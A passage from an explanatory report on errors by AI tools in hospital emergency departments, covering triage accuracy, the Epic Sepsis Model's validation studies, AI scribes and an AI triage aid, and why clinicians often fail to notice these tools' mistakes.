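# AI errors in hospital emergency care: why staff miss them and how they can be caught

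## How AI is used in an emergency department and what counts as an error

An emergency department takes patients without an appointment at any hour. Its staff have to decide who can wait, usually before anyone knows what is wrong. Hospitals use two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) in this work. Predictive AI computes a risk from a patient's data, such as the chance that an infection will become life-threatening. Generative AI uses large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, to write notes, summaries and discharge letters. Both kinds make mistakes, as do nurses and doctors, and whether a mistake harms the patient often depends on whether somebody notices it in time.

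These tools are now common in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, 81% of which reported using AI. The most common use, at 73%, was the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. About 70% used models that predict inpatients' risks, 34% used AI to generate discharge summaries and 33% used it to generate summaries for nursing handover. These figures cover whole hospitals, and a hospital may well use a scribe in its clinics but not in its emergency department.

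There is less data on emergency departments themselves. Shy, Baloescu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 658 American emergency physicians between September 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 22% used AI decision support, 18% used ambient documentation and only 4% reported AI for triage. About 2% of the professional college's members replied, so the percentages are rough, and they are probably out of date. More importantly here, 58% were not sure whether their health system used AI to run the department (triage, bed capacity, staffing), and a doctor who doesn't know that a tool is running is poorly placed to catch its mistakes.

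### One patient, from the door to home

In this invented example, a 70-year-old woman with diabetes has been weak and confused since the morning, and her daughter brings her to the emergency department on a weekday evening.

A triage nurse sees the patient first. Triage means sorting arriving patients by how urgently they need care, usually on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse takes the patient's pulse, blood pressure and temperature, asks some questions and assigns a level. In some departments, software also suggests a level based on the same measurements, and sometimes on the nurse's notes and the patient's history.

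While she waits, another program may be estimating her risk of sepsis, a runaway response to infection in which organs begin to fail. This program, called a sepsis alert, recalculates the risk as vital signs and laboratory results enter the record, and displays a warning if the risk passes a threshold. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026), a letter from an emergency physician in India, points out that developers build these alerts as prediction models, but their value depends on whether they change care safely. The letter also cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies by Kim and colleagues, in which sepsis alerts were associated with about a fifth lower mortality. When an alert is faulty, finding the fault makes more sense than giving up on alerts.

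Next a doctor examines her while an ambient scribe records the conversation. Scribes are attractive because they can save time. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026) cites an emergency department study in which median documentation time on shift was 165 seconds with a scribe and 230 without. The paper adds that errors and clinically relevant omissions remain.

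At the change of shift, a language model may condense the patient's record for the next team. The scoping review *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models* reports that Genes and colleagues generated structured transfer summaries for emergency handovers this way. By morning the patient seems better, and a second doctor sends her home with antibiotic tablets and a discharge note, which may also have started as an AI draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested such drafts on 50 cases. Median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds when physicians used the assistant. Their notes were also more complete and more correct than the ones they wrote alone, so the unaided note can't be treated as a gold standard.

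### Triage levels and the two ways to get them wrong

More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index. Level 1 is for patients who need immediate life-saving intervention, and level 2 is for high-risk situations. For the remaining patients, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource each will need, such as blood tests, a scan or fluids by drip. Patients who need two or more are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. *High- and Low-Complexity Features of Non-Critical Adult Patients in the Emergency Department* describes the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, which also has five levels but ties them to maximum waiting times for the first medical assessment.

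Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than her condition requires, and over-triage means giving her a more urgent one. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the level nurses assigned with what each patient turned out to need, across 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. The level was wrong in 32.2% of visits, with under-triage in 3.3% and over-triage in 28.9%. This measure treats the patient's later needs as if the nurse could have known them at triage, so some of these "errors" were surely reasonable decisions. Other errors look avoidable. Among patients assigned level 3 who belonged at level 2, one common sign of the mistake was a later dose of concentrated glucose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who got it were already taking insulin or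 tablets that lower blood sugar, which was in their pharmacy records before they arrived.

Any AI triage tool has to be judged against that baseline, taking into account that the two mistakes aren't equally harmful. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, looked at 5,929 patients with a bleed around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta (the body's main artery) or a major heart attack. Nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them. Under-triaged patients with an aortic tear waited 8.9 minutes longer for a scan order and 64 minutes longer for transfer or admission. Earlier studies put the death rate for the most dangerous form of aortic tear at 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin. Under-triaged patients with a brain bleed waited 33.3 minutes longer for a blood-pressure medication order but only 2.4 minutes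 longer for a scan order, and the 2.4-minute delay may make no clinical difference.

Over-triage takes beds and staff from other patients, and in a crowded department it can push a sicker patient down the queue. For injured patients, the American College of Surgeons still suggests accepting 25% to 35% over-triage but only 5% under-triage, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*. The German article *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites a study by Tignanelli and colleagues in which the death rate was 30% among patients who met the criteria for a full trauma team but didn't get one, and 21% among those whom staff triaged correctly. The article's own few under-triaged patients all survived, so the effect of under-triage on survival varies.

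Designers can adjust where a tool falls on this trade-off by making it more or less cautious. In their systematic review of triage technology, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) estimated that AI assistance might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. That is three or four extra false alarms for each additional critical patient found, which seems worthwhile judging by the aortic figures. However, these numbers are projections based on assumptions, and nobody has observed them on a ward.

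### Four measures, and one that reassures too easily

In a hypothetical example, a department runs a sepsis alert on 2,000 patients, 60 of whom have sepsis. The alert flags 60% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of those without it (its specificity).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 36 | 97 | 133 |
| No alert | 24 | 1,843 | 1,867 |
| Total | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

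Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the columns of this table. Staff at the bedside need the rows, which show how likely sepsis is when the alert has fired and when it hasn't. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
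| Sensitivity | flagged and ill ÷ all ill | 36 ÷ 60 = 60% |
| Specificity | unflagged and not ill ÷ all not ill | 1,843 ÷ 1,940 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value | flagged and ill ÷ all flagged | 36 ÷ 133 = 27% |
| Negative predictive value | unflagged and not ill ÷ all unflagged | 1,843 ÷ 1,867 = 98.7% |

Even with a specificity of 95%, nearly three in four alerts are false because the base rate, the share of patients who have sepsis, is low. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 32 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces more false alerts than true ones.

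The last row can mislead. "No alert" is right almost 99% of the time, yet the tool missed 24 of the 60 patients with sepsis (40%). The negative predictive value is high because 97% of the patients never had sepsis, so even a broken alert that never fired would score 97%. When a supplier quotes a high negative predictive value for a rare condition, it is worth asking for the sensitivity.

An alert's predictive values also depend on how common the condition is among the patients it monitors. In a unit where 300 of 2,000 patients have sepsis, the same alert's positive predictive value rises to 68% and its negative predictive value drops to 93%.

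Nurses' triage shows the same pattern. Only 3.3% of visits were under-triaged, but for critically ill patients Sax and colleagues put the sensitivity of the Emergency Severity Index at 65.9%, with a specificity of 83.4%. Unaided staff therefore missed about a third of the sickest patients, close to the invented alert's miss rate.

Research papers often report a different figure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who isn't ill. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of AI triage in adults and found a high AUC of 0.874. But the AUC doesn't depend on any one alert threshold, so a nurse can't tell from it how many patients the tool will miss at her hospital's chosen threshold.

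### Errors on the screen and errors that leave nothing to see

If the woman with diabetes does have early sepsis, the software's suggestion of level 3 is an error, because she needed level 2. The nurse can see that number on the screen and compare it with the patient's condition. Later, the draft note contains a normal abdominal examination that nobody performed. This is a fabrication, often called a hallucination, which is a statement that nothing in the encounter or the source record supports. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes, includes examinations that never occurred among its examples. Staff can see and question the false sentence, but it doesn't necessarily look wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine* (2025), emergency physicians Amiot and Potier warn that invented content is convincing and hard to spot under time pressure.

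A missed alert is one that should have fired and did not, so when the sepsis alert misses a patient, nothing appears on the screen. In the worked example, the screen looked the same for the 24 patients with undetected sepsis as for the 1,843 who had none. An omission, a relevant fact left out of a note or summary, is also hard to see. If the daughter mentioned a drug allergy and the draft lacks it, the draft still reads as a complete note. Some omissions come from how a tool works. A scribe processes sound, so it can't record mottled skin or a grimace unless somebody mentions it aloud. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a chart-summary tool in UC San Diego Health's record system that used only selected kinds of note, so its summaries couldn't include facts recorded only elsewhere.

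Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians take the absence of an alert as active reassurance, and more so when the tool has a better reputation. A low sepsis score might lead a nurse to recheck vital signs less often. If the patient then deteriorates, the incident record shows that a clinician missed something but not that the AI played a part. They add that having clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's, a known remedy for over-reliance, can't work when no output arrives, because nothing prompts clinicians to commit. They haven't tested this theory. Their claim about the remedy also seems too strong for triage, where every patient gets a level and a nurse could always record hers first. The claim is harder to rebut for alerts that fire on a few patients in a hundred.

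Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to do nothing because the machine gave no prompt. It can therefore occur whether or not the machine displays anything.

### What noticing takes, and why the setting works against it

Hospitals mostly rely on human review, in which a person checks AI output before or after it affects care. To catch an error, the reviewer needs a visible trace of it, information from outside the AI to compare with that trace, enough time to make the comparison, and the authority to act on a doubt.

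The independent information may matter most, because it can protect a patient even when nobody notices the original mistake. In the 2025 study by Sax and colleagues, for example, nurses gave 16.1% of heart attack patients a middling triage level, but under-triage changed the timing of their tests by less than a minute. All 21 departments had a rule that triage nurses get a rapid electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, for patients with a possible heart attack, and the median time to that order was under five minutes at every triage level. There was no similar routine for the patients with aortic tears.

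Staff need the authority to act on their own judgment, which is easy to overlook. A triage nurse who thinks that level 3 is wrong must be able to change it immediately, which is why Amiot and Potier call for structured override processes. When the software misses a case of sepsis, staff must be free to start treatment without an alert.

Staff throughout the department are short of time. The triage nurse sees each patient only briefly and usually hasn't met them before, so has no earlier impression for comparison. In the study by Song and colleagues, physicians spent half a minute on each assisted discharge note, which was good for productivity but leaves little time to check a draft against the chart. Interruptions reduce that time further. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* and found that interruptions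 fell mostly on triage, medication tasks and handovers. Alarms and other technology were among the sources, so an alert meant to catch an error is another interruption. Only one study measured task errors directly, and the review doesn't establish that interruptions harm patients.

After a handover, the new doctor has less first-hand information to check the note against. The doctor who examined the woman at nine in the evening heard her daughter mention the allergy and might notice that it is missing from the note. The doctor who takes over at seven in the morning has only the summary, and would have to open the full record or go and ask to learn about the allergy.

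Then she goes home. If she collapses two days later and an ambulance takes her to another hospital, the nurse and both doctors may never hear of it. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* notes that clinicians often don't know how their actions affect patients' later health, and that learning from outcomes is especially hard in emergency medicine. The 11 emergency clinicians interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* checked their own past diagnoses in what the study calls a "fragmented, inconsistent process".

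An error that nobody notices during a shift will stay hidden unless someone looks for it in the records. Hospitals can start checking for errors before launch through silent running, in which a tool runs on live patients but staff don't see its output, and the output is later compared with what happened. One such test isn't enough because tools are subject to drift, meaning their performance changes over time as patients, practice, data or the software change.

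## The Epic Sepsis Model: alerts that came late or never came

The Epic Sepsis Model is the sepsis alert that American nurses are most likely to see. It is part of the electronic patient record that Epic Systems makes and many US hospitals use. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Several groups have tested it against patients' records, and their results show how an alert can work badly for years while the people who see it every day have no way to tell.

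Sepsis often looks like a milder illness at first. A patient may have a fever, a fast pulse or confusion, and no single test can confirm sepsis. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associated each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Unaided staff also miss cases. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, said, "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis."

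### From a score to an interruption

The model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 and usually recalculates it every 15 minutes. It uses what is already in the record, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and medication. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 40 doesn't mean a 40% chance. Each hospital picks the score threshold for an alert.

In the two Houston emergency departments discussed below, the threshold was a score of 6. A warning interrupted doctors and nurses only when they opened the chart of a patient who had reached it. A patient in the waiting room could therefore score well above 6 without staff knowing until someone had a reason to open her chart.

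Epic has released two versions of the model. Version 1, from 2018, is a penalised logistic regression. It gives each fact about the patient a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small, which reduces the influence of chance patterns in the original data. Epic derived the weights from patients at three health organisations, and they are the same at every hospital that uses this version.

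Version 2, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the patient, so the model can treat a fast pulse differently depending on whether the patient has a fever. Training builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can train version 2 on data from their own past patients.

In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic's figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

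### Version 1 in two Houston emergency departments

Doubts about version 1 were public by 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC (often written AUROC) of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported a far higher figure. At a threshold of 6, the model caught a third of the patients with sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that his team and Epic defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

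Harris Health, the public hospital system in Houston, switched on version 1 of the model in December 2022. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined every adult visit to the system's two emergency departments in 2023. They counted a patient as septic if staff had ordered a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and an antibiotic, and the patient's score on a standard scale of organ failure had risen by two points. They treated the time of that rise as the onset of sepsis. The table below rearranges their figures.

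| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis began within six hours after the alert | 550 | – | 550 |
| Sepsis at any other time | 1,703 | 3,180 | 4,883 |
| No sepsis | 4,930 | 135,522 | 140,452 |
| Total | 7,183 | 138,702 | 145,885 |

The alert fired at some point during the stay for 2,253 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 41.5%. Of all alerts, 31.4% were for patients who had sepsis. These figures count an alert as correct even if it appeared after the patient was already septic. The six-hour figures count only the 550 patients in the top row as correctly flagged, which gives a positive predictive value of 7.6% (550 of 7,183). The published six-hour sensitivity is 14.7%.

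Even the 14.7% figure overstates how often the alert gave timely warning. It is the 550 septic patients with a timely alert divided by 3,730, which is those 550 plus the 3,180 who had no alert. The calculation groups the other 1,703 septic patients, whose alert came at the wrong time, with the patients without sepsis, so they count as false alarms instead of misses. If they are counted as septic, the alert gave timely warning for 550 of 5,433 patients, or about 10%. The paper's timing analysis, however, reports 1,126 patients with an alert in the six hours before onset, which would raise the share to 21%. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

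Half of the septic patients who had an alert got it after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. The researchers also simulated an alert that fired at random. It caught only 1.27% of cases, so the real model did better than chance. But the random alert's negative predictive value was 98%, no worse than the model's 97.7%, so a hospital that judged its alert by that figure would have found either one acceptable.

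Houston's doctors and nurses found the 3,180 septic patients with no alert on their own. All of these patients had orders for cultures and antibiotics, because the definition of sepsis required them. Ostermayer and colleagues conclude that the alert added little, and they doubt that staff would have entirely missed the patients for whom it fired in time. The study covers a single county system with mostly Hispanic and Black patients, who probably differ from those on whom Epic built the model. The onset times also depend on the quality of the measurements in the record.

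### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients and just switched it on. The data cover 227,091 visits and stays between 2023 and 2025. To compare the health systems on equal terms, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one to catch 60% of the patients with sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
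|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before sepsis criteria (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This model is much better than the one in Houston, although roughly five or six of every seven patients it flagged still had no sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, the alert threshold had to be set at 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, a group of hospitals around Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, its alert would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and nothing on the staff's screens would have shown the difference.

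Version 2 did worse at Michigan and Oregon, two large referral hospitals whose patients are sicker and more often develop sepsis days into a stay. That pattern is encouraging for emergency departments. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within a single health system, Mass General Brigham in the northeastern US, where they ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Ranking patients by risk is easier in the emergency department, where a new arrival may have anything from a sprained ankle to septic shock, than in intensive care, where nearly everyone looks ill.

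### Twenty-four false alerts for each true one

A model can have an AUC of 0.9 and still exhaust staff with its alerts. Most validations use a single score for each patient's stay, usually the highest, whereas staff have to deal with alerts one at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model both ways in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals where version 2 was running silently and without local tuning.

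Judged by patient, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for each true one. When the researchers checked hour by hour whether a score above the threshold was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the usual method, judging by patient, overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the last eight hours before onset, so a false alarm on Monday isn't counted if the patient becomes septic on Wednesday. For everyone else, it uses the whole stay, which is usually short and leaves less time for false alarms.

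Tuning improves the model's ranking of patients by risk more than it reduces staff workload. At the four tuned systems, the AUC for sepsis within 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85, but staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one such case.

Somebody who has dismissed twenty alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may close it without reading it, which is known as alert fatigue. The late alerts in Houston also cause it, because a doctor who gets warnings about patients she is already treating learns that she can ignore alerts. Neither Ostermayer's team nor Tuttle's measured how staff responded to alerts, so their studies show the conditions for alert fatigue but not its effect on patients.

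Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining ones would be no more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They attribute this to early false alarms suppressing later alerts that would have been right. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because a muted hour can count as a miss even when staff have just read a correct alert. But the problem is still real for emergency departments. In the first two hours, 13.6% of scores crossed the threshold, compared with less than 3% afterwards, so a mute would often begin soon after arrival, and 72% of the sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours.

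### Why the failures were hard to see

#### The score rose with the doctors' own suspicion

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 of the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured the model's performance three times, each time excluding more of the late scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
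|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered a first test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate, a substance in the blood that doctors measure when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Because Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score and trigger an alert. The alert would look to her like an independent second opinion, even though it was partly based on her own suspicion.

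Researchers call this label leakage, because the data used for the prediction already contain a hint of the answer. It makes a model look excellent in a retrospective test but adds little at the bedside. Leakage is only part of the explanation here, because there is also less information of any kind early in a stay. The researchers checked for that with a simple model of their own that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Version 1's AUC fell further, which fits the leakage explanation, but early prediction at this hospital was evidently hard for any model.

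#### A patient whom nobody suspected could not count as a miss

The Houston study and the validation of version 2 both counted patients as septic only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics for them. Wong and colleagues also required at least two doses of antibiotics, and they acknowledge that their test includes no untreated septic patients.

Suppose that the 70-year-old woman with diabetes has sepsis but gets a low score, and that her doctor blames her confusion on dehydration and sends her home without cultures or antibiotics. In the Houston table, she would be one of the 135,522 patients with neither an alert nor sepsis. Missing a patient whom the doctor also misses is the worst failure a sepsis alert can have, but here it would count as a true negative and slightly raise the model's specificity. The 3,180 recorded misses are, by definition, patients whom somebody treated. These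 studies therefore can't settle whether the alert is better or worse than unaided staff at finding the patients whom staff overlook, which is the main reason for having an alert.

Alerts can also affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics "just in case", and if the patient's organ scores then happen to worsen, those orders make her count as a sepsis case that the model predicted. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility and point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change at any of their systems after version 2 arrived. The silent tests in Boston are more convincing because no clinician saw a score that could prompt an order, and the AUC by patient was still 0.86 to 0.89.

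Results also depend on which definition of sepsis researchers choose. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same patients and scores, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. At a threshold of 9, the positive predictive value was 11.4% under one definition and 5.9% under another. A hospital and a supplier using different definitions can therefore both report honest figures that differ by about a factor of two.

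#### The first hour did not count

Version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, and Epic recommends disregarding them. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and left out the patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. That removed between 9.8% (at Emory) and 30.1% (at Michigan) of the sepsis cases.

From the staff's point of view, the alert did not work for these patients. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity from 60% to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Many of them may have been so obviously ill that staff needed no alert, so the harm could be small. But a triage nurse usually sees a patient before any blood results exist, so version 2 often has no reliable prediction to offer when the nurse decides how long the patient can wait.

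### The case for the alert

The best argument for the Epic model is that version 2 improved considerably on version 1. Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in the background at the same four systems, and version 2 performed better at every site and every threshold. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At 60% sensitivity, its positive predictive value was 7% to 14%, about half of version 2's.

Version 2 also seems to depend much less on doctors' orders. When Wong and colleagues moved the cutoff for predictions from the formal onset of sepsis to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC fell by at most 0.03. Among the septic patients whom the model flagged in advance, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order. At Oregon, however, a quarter of these patients had no lead time.

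Dutta and colleagues likewise found no drop when they used only scores from before the culture or antibiotic orders, at least under the definition they had used to train the model. But using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. This sizeable fall seems to conflict with their conclusion that performance did not degrade before clinicians recognised sepsis. However, a summary measure of precision also rose in this comparison, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed too.

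An alert that comes a few hours before sepsis onset might still come after a careful doctor would have acted. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians written accounts of eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics (*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*). On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that Epic used to train version 2. At Mass General Brigham, the median alert came 3.4 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. But sepsis is much easier to spot in a tidy case summary than in a full department. Doctors at the four health systems often placed their first order after the alert, so an alert could probably bring them closer to the timing that the surveyed clinicians chose.

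There is little evidence that the Epic model improves patient outcomes. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that linked it to better outcomes, a before-and-after comparison by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower once the alert was in use. They give it little weight. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that is paying more attention to sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. The meta-analysis that Kshatri cites found lower mortality with sepsis alerts in general, not with Epic's in particular. None of the studies of version 2 discussed here measured its effect on deaths.

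An alert with mediocre accuracy may still help children with sepsis get treated sooner. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared about 268,000 emergency visits before an alert was introduced with 331,000 afterwards. The alert interrupted the nurse, and staff then held a short team meeting to decide what to do. The model predicted sepsis less well than its vendor (not named in the abstract) had reported. Yet children with sepsis got their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner. Their average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, which could be chance. The team meeting may have mattered as much as the model, and a before-and-after study can't separate their effects.

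Epic defends the older version too. After the Michigan study, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a later meta-analysis, in which researchers at Northwell Health pooled outside tests of Epic's models and found an AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic had a stronger reply this time, which was that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of version 2, but also a good reason for organisations still on version 1 to stop using it. For an emergency department, the evidence for version 1 is too weak to justify the interruptions.

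### What staff could have noticed on shift

If the woman with diabetes had come to one of the Houston departments in 2023, her doctor could have recognized a late alert just by remembering that the cultures were already ordered. But the doctor probably wouldn't have considered it an error, because the alert was correct, and several such alerts might even have raised her opinion of the tool. The record shows the time of each alert and order, so anyone who suspects a pattern of late alerts can compare them.

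Staff can also recognize a false alert once the patient turns out to have something else, but a single one looks like reasonable caution. At Tufts Medicine, the Boston-area system that Tuttle and colleagues studied, version 2 flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, so an alert for a 70-year-old is weak evidence by itself. In patients under 34, the model missed 35 of 54 sepsis cases. A nurse could not work out either rate from her own patients.

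In Houston, 95% of patients had no alert, so a missing one gave staff nothing to notice. An alert could be missing because the score was too low, because nobody had opened the chart or, at a hospital with version 2, because the blood count wasn't back or an earlier alert had muted the next one. Staff can't tell these causes apart during a shift, but they can find out beforehand which version their hospital runs, what the alert threshold is and how long one alert mutes the next.

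They can also know that the absence of an alert is only weak evidence against sepsis. Of the Houston patients without an alert, 2.3% had sepsis, compared with 3.7% of all patients. Suppose the triage nurse estimates a 30% chance of sepsis from the patient's confusion, pulse and the daughter's account. Given version 1's sensitivity and specificity over the whole stay, the absence of an alert should lower her estimate to about 21%. With version 2, at the thresholds Wong and colleagues used, it should lower her estimate to between 15% and 17%. The drop should probably be smaller in practice, because her estimate and the model's score are partly based on the same pulse and temperature, and even a 15% chance is too high to leave the patient in the waiting room.

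## AI-suggested triage levels at three US emergency departments

Unlike a sepsis alert, which shows nothing for most patients, an AI triage tool suggests a level for every patient, so the nurse always has a suggestion to compare with her own impression. Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, studied such a tool in daily use at three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven health system. After the departments adopted it, nurses recognised more of the sickest patients and also gave many more patients a low-urgency level. The first change is plainly good, but the published figures only partly show whether the extra low-urgency levels were right.

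### From vital signs to a suggested level

The tool uses information that triage nurses already collect. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later economic study of the same departments, lists the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, main complaint and active medical problems. The tool uses these to estimate the probability of three outcomes.

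| Predicted outcome | Definition | Levels it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Critical care | Death in hospital or admission to intensive care | 1 and 2 |
| Emergency surgery | An operation within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next | 1 and 2 |
| Hospital admission | Admission to hospital | 3, 4 and 5 |

If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The Emergency Severity Index instead bases these three levels on how many resources a patient needs. A young man with stomach pain who needs blood tests and a scan but will almost certainly go home is a level 3 under the index. The tool could well rate him a 4, which probably explains part of the shift towards less urgent levels.

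The algorithm is a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. Each hospital has its own version. Within seconds the nurse sees a suggested level and a sentence or two of reasons. The reasons come from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs by measuring how much adding each input changes the predicted risk, averaged over the different orders in which the inputs could be added.

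Suppose the average patient has a 20% chance of admission. For the 70-year-old woman with diabetes, age might add 12 percentage points and diabetes 3, while walking in subtracts 6 and a normal temperature subtracts 4, giving her a 25% chance. The reasons on the screen would accurately describe this calculation but could still mislead. If the nurse entered "weakness" as the main complaint, the woman's confusion would be missing from both the calculation and the displayed reasons.

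The nurse then marks whether she agrees and assigns a level herself, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the study. She can choose a different level from the one on the screen.

### What changed when the tool arrived

Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before each department switched the tool on with the 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits. The departments started using it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The table combines their results with the visit counts that Levin and colleagues published.

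| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Critical-care patients whom nurses recognised at triage | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The best argument for the tool is that nurses got better at recognizing critical-care patients while the share of patients they placed at levels 1 and 2 fell. They put almost the same number of patients in those levels as before, so the improvement didn't come from extra caution. They still missed about one in six of the patients who went on to intensive care or died in hospital.

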